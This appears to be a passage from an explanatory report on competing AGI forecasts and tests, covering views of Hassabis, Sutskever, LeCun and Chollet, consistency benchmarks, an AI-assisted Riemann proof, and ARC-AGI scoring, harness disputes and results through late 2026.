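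Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years when asked how long it might take for a system to learn as well as a person and then become superhuman. He gave no calculation. His target also differs from Hassabis's. He imagines a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job after starting it. This is closer to the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI than to a finished expert.

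The two men also disagree about what is holding research back. In April 2026 Hassabis named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. Sutskever thinks the field has more companies than ideas, and he pointed out that AlexNet needed two graphics chips and the transformer no more than 64. He expects current methods to keep improving, earn enormous revenue and then "peter out" before they produce a humanlike learner. Models' success in mathematics since he made that prediction doesn't refute it, because the first student in his analogy would also be superb at a subject with endless practice problems. Large gains in subjects a model had not practised would be much stronger evidence against him.

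### LeCun's objection

At Davos, Hassabis appeared on stage with Amodei, who said that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year and Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, spoke separately and was more skeptical than Hassabis, saying that language models will never reach human-level intelligence.

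LeCun agrees with much of Hassabis's diagnosis. He too thinks that a system must predict the consequences of its actions in order to plan, and that current systems lack the world model to do so. But Hassabis leads the development of Google's Gemini models and expects a breakthrough or two to be enough, while LeCun wants to start from something other than language models. According to Kahn, he argued that language models succeed "because language is easy", and that AI systems can pass the bar exam but people still don't have domestic robots. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is training world models on video. These models are meant to predict what happens to objects and concepts without predicting every pixel.

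Recent results weaken the claim that today's models can't handle physical space, at least when they only have to answer questions about it. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on spatial questions about real scenes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category. For example, it scored 85.6% when judging whether objects were within a given distance, while people scored 71.3%. The model had no special components for three-dimensional space. People still did better than all the off-the-shelf models on simulated scenes, and the comparisons are rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. LeCun's stronger point is about acting in the world, which this kind of test doesn't measure.

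### Are the models still jagged?

Hassabis's complaint about consistency is easier to check, and researchers at his company have done so. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the questions come in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants.

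The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Given several attempts, all five could solve every family, so they had the ability but used it unreliably, which is very close to what Hassabis described.

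But some of the drop comes from requiring four right answers in a row. A model that makes random errors 3% of the time will manage that only about 89% of the time, even if rewording never confuses it. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. They chose tasks that most people can do, but people might not get every variant right every time.

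Visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text. People no longer seem to outperform the best models on written trick questions. The SimpleBench team, whose test of such questions had nine people averaging 83.7%, has crossed out its statement that people outperform every model. By late 2026 the best models were still jagged, mostly in visual perception, but much less jagged than when Hassabis called "PhD intelligence" nonsense.

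### Does the Riemann proof count as invention?

Hassabis said at Davos that AI had begun to tackle unproved conjectures, but that producing breakthrough conjectures would be "much harder". Ten months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

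The proof doesn't meet Hassabis's standard, because Bernhard Riemann supplied the conjecture. Claude also didn't work alone, as Torres cites an account of months of repeated work under expert guidance. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also found that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for that month's results in mathematics and physics.

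Yet settling a problem this hard requires inventing something, such as intermediate statements worth proving. Number theorists are already discussing what the new ideas could lead to. It will take time to find out how original they are, because Alpöge published no readable paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to 60,000 pages. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof ought to give people insight. That matters a great deal to mathematicians, but a system could invent things that people don't yet understand.

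*On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) describes a colleague who denied that AI is creative because no AI has posed a question on a par with Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. That charge would be unfair to Hassabis, who was already asking for new conjectures in January 2025. But his standard is extremely high. Hardly any mathematician has posed a question as fruitful as Riemann's, so a system that fails to do so may still be more inventive than almost everyone alive.

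New conjectures are also harder to score than proofs. A program can generate thousands of them, and mathematicians may need decades to learn which ones matter. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI. The name recalls his earlier question about relativity, which is easier to score because physicists already know the answer is valuable. To test a model fairly, a developer would have to train it only on text written before Einstein's discovery, a small fraction of the text used to train today's models. A model could then fail because it lacks inventiveness or because it needs more text than existed in Einstein's day.

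## What do the ARC critics object, and what have the tests shown?

François Chollet agrees that AI models have become very skilled, but he objects that developers can increase skill by adding training data, so a high score on familiar tasks is poor evidence about unfamiliar ones. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024), he described language models as stores of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. Given a prompt, the model fetches the program that fits and runs it, a process he called "memorize, fetch, apply". He argued that such a model can reach any level of skill at any task with the right data, but can't cope with anything really new.

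If he is right, forecasts of AGI based on rising scores could be badly wrong, because scores would rise only where developers had collected data. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to remove the advantage of collecting data.

### From grids to games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the shape with a hole in it. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and space, not language or facts. Each has its own rule, and official scoring uses puzzles that developers haven't seen, so memorized answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in each puzzle. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30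 for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

Keeping the puzzles secret protected the tests less than Chollet had hoped. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles in the same style, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with both tests, deliberately or not. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a grid of numbers, took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta. Those are ARC's colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The model had clearly seen ARC data in training, though we can't tell from this how much the data raised its score.

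ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no explanation of the rules or the aim. One game, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out how to move, what happens on meeting a guard and how the patrols behave, and to guess what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

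The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and designed them to be unlike the public ones. It also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

### How the foundation scores a game

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many moves a model needs. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the model made, then

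*level score = (h ÷ a)²*

If a person needs 10 moves and the model needs 100, the ratio is 0.1, and squaring it gives a score of 1% instead of 10%. A model that takes twice as many moves as a person scores 25%. In official runs, the model that needs 100 moves would score zero, because testers stop a run once it has used five times the human median. The lowest score for finishing a level is therefore about 4%.

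A model that beats the baseline on a level gets a little extra credit, which can make up for slower levels in the same game. (*ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about how much, because the text limits a level's score to 115%, but the printed formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%.) The score for a game is capped at 100%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes four levels out of five can get at most 67%.

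The human baseline is more demanding than it sounds because it excludes people who got stuck. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the foundation ranked the people who completed it by number of moves and took the median, so 100% represents a typical *successful* player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

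### From o3 to GPT-6.2

Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. That December, the foundation joined Sam Altman to present results for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. The larger run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles.

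Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, which he thought scaling up GPT-4 would not have achieved. But he didn't consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he predicted that its score might fall below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. In a May 2025 paper, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on that test, although the o3 that OpenAI released that spring differed from the December version.

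Models then caught up on ARC-AGI-2 as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 took only months. The table gives scores on the 55 "semi-private" ARC-AGI-3 games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. The standard harness is the same for every company, while a provider adapter uses the company's own memory features.

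| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the July record. The foundation's results table lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the scores it gives for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are adapter scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results the foundation released on December 4, gives the standard-harness scores for October and November. Mowshowitz had given 79% for Fable 5.2 in November. By either figure, Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter.

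### What should a model be allowed to remember?

The two columns exist because of a dispute in July 2026. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% even though it had finished *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics. Its staff traced much of the low score to the harness. Sol reasons privately before each move, but the official harness deleted that reasoning after the move and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

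OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and compaction summarizes old material that would otherwise be lost. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

Both of those scores are for the 25 public games, which are easier. The 7.8% is for the semi-private games, as *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also notes. The settings therefore roughly tripled Sol's score, while the fivefold rise from 7.8% to 38.3% compares different games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also compares different games, because Opus 5's 30.2% is for the semi-private ones.

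Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but approved of general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but said he could accept this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. In September the foundation said it would publish both kinds of score.

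He has good reason to exclude custom harnesses. In the foundation's own trials, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions and use it to plan. This approach reached 99% on the public games without changing any weights. The models evidently had more ability than their official scores reflected, but people who design a harness after playing the public games may build in some of what they learned.

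The standard harness tests how well a model plays when it has to decide what to write down and then work from its notes, while an adapter lets it use the memory its developer designed for it. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players kept their memories. The foundation still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness.

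Memory greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, and 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Most of Astra's failures on the standard harness therefore seem to come from losing track of what it had worked out. This is encouraging for Amodei's idea that a model can learn a job from a long enough input, but a successful human attempt at one of these games typically takes eight minutes, while learning a job takes months.

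### How much do the scores prove?

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The organization had expected people to stay more efficient even after models could finish the games. The private games are new and come without instructions, so these results are strong evidence against the view that models can only retrieve stored programs.

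Astra's score is weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defines it, because it doesn't account for practice before the game. If OpenAI trained Astra on a vast number of invented games, the score wouldn't show it. The private games are different enough that memorized solutions wouldn't help, but habits such as trying each control once might help.

Chollet would say that such training gave OpenAI's model much of its skill without making it better at learning new tasks, while Amodei would see the generalization he expects from broad practice. Their disagreement affects the date of AGI only if similar practice is hard to supply for other kinds of work, as it probably is for a receptionist's job.

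The score also doesn't count computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game plus $5 for each game they completed. Companies can probably reduce the cost of these runs, so it is a weak reason to think AGI will arrive late.

### Can a small model do it?

Some researchers have tried to solve the puzzles without pretraining on the web. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters (weights) scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 21,000 times as many parameters. The smaller model was trained from scratch, meaning that it didn't start from an existing model. It may still have been trained on large numbers of generated puzzles, as was the winner of the 2025 ARC contest, which scored 24%.

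Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a clearer case of learning from little data. He trained a small model for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using ARC's own puzzles with the test answers hidden. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

These results show that a system can acquire some skill at ARC puzzles without reading trillions of words. They also show that a system can do well on the puzzles without being general, since these small models can't do ordinary tasks outside them. Likewise, the 91.25% with which Yi-Chia Chen's system won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't show that the system is general. For this reason, the foundation tries to keep systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard.

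Chollet thinks the efficient route to AGI is program synthesis, searching for a short program that explains the data. For the puzzle about holes, the search would try combinations of simple operations, such as "find the shapes" and "keep those with a hole", until one reproduced every example. A computer can check each candidate exactly by running it, and a short rule that fits several examples will often fit the next. But there are soon too many combinations to try them all, so Chollet wants a neural network to suggest which ones to try. He saw o3 as a partial version of this, because it seemed to search through chains of reasoning. But the chains were in ordinary language, so o3 couldn't test them by running them.

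Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program-synthesis system with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. These results support Chollet's claim about efficiency and his view that search needs a neural network, though the leading language models score far higher.

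Those models have also started to do something like program synthesis. On the standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, with entries such as "extend8 to3" for a planned move. When testers let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for the game tu93, then added programs for combat and patrols and checked its predictions against the game. A language model that writes and tests its own programs might make a separate search system unnecessary. Chollet has a commercial stake in the question because he co-founded Ndea, which is trying to build AGI with program synthesis.

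Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, in which explicit symbols stand for objects and rules. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, counts Astra's notation as an example and calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build such models. The notes do show that symbols help. But Marcus concedes that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI built in special machinery for the symbols. If Astra simply learned to write them in training, the result also supports his opponents.

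Marcus found Astra impressive but didn't accept the ARC scores as proof of AGI, and he challenged Greg Brockman's talk of an "AGI era". He thought the key question was how robust the new ability is. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended work.

### Have the critics moved the test?

The foundation has introduced a harder test each time models caught up with the last one. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3 scored 87.5% on it. Models scored close to 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within 15 months, and Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. Someone who expects AGI soon could reasonably complain that the critics will never accept any result.

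ARC's creators reply that they never claimed passing the test would prove AGI. When Chollet praised o3, he also wrote that "passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" and that ARC-AGI-2 had been in the works since 2022. His criterion was instead that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. By that standard, the foundation has to keep making new tests, and the fact that each one lasts less time than the one before is a sign that AGI is getting closer.

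This answers the charge of bad faith, but the critics have also changed their account of what AI lacks. Before o3, Chollet said language models couldn't adapt to novelty. In April 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* argued instead that reasoning models can automate work only in fields where they have enough knowledge and exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is hard to reconcile with the knowledge requirement, unless OpenAI gave it a lot of practice on similar ones. It doesn't test the feedback requirement, because the games have fixed rules and a clear way to win. ARC Prize acknowledges that limitation and says Astra is progress towards generalization but not AGI.

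In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) also said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The ARC scores don't show whether he is right, because Astra combines pretraining with reinforcement learning and OpenAI hasn't said how much each contributed.

Chollet expects AGI around 2030 or in the early 2030s, which is close to the company leaders' forecasts. He disagrees with them more about the method than about the date. His forecast also suggests he doesn't think a model's skill will always be limited to what it has practised.

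The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Hassabis also wants AGI to be inventive, but at the level of the greatest scientists. The ARC tests have always used tasks that ordinary people can do without training. If that remains true of ARC-AGI-4, it will test the small inventions people make when nothing they know quite works. A model's failure on tasks that ordinary people can't do without training would not count against its being AGI by Chollet's criterion.
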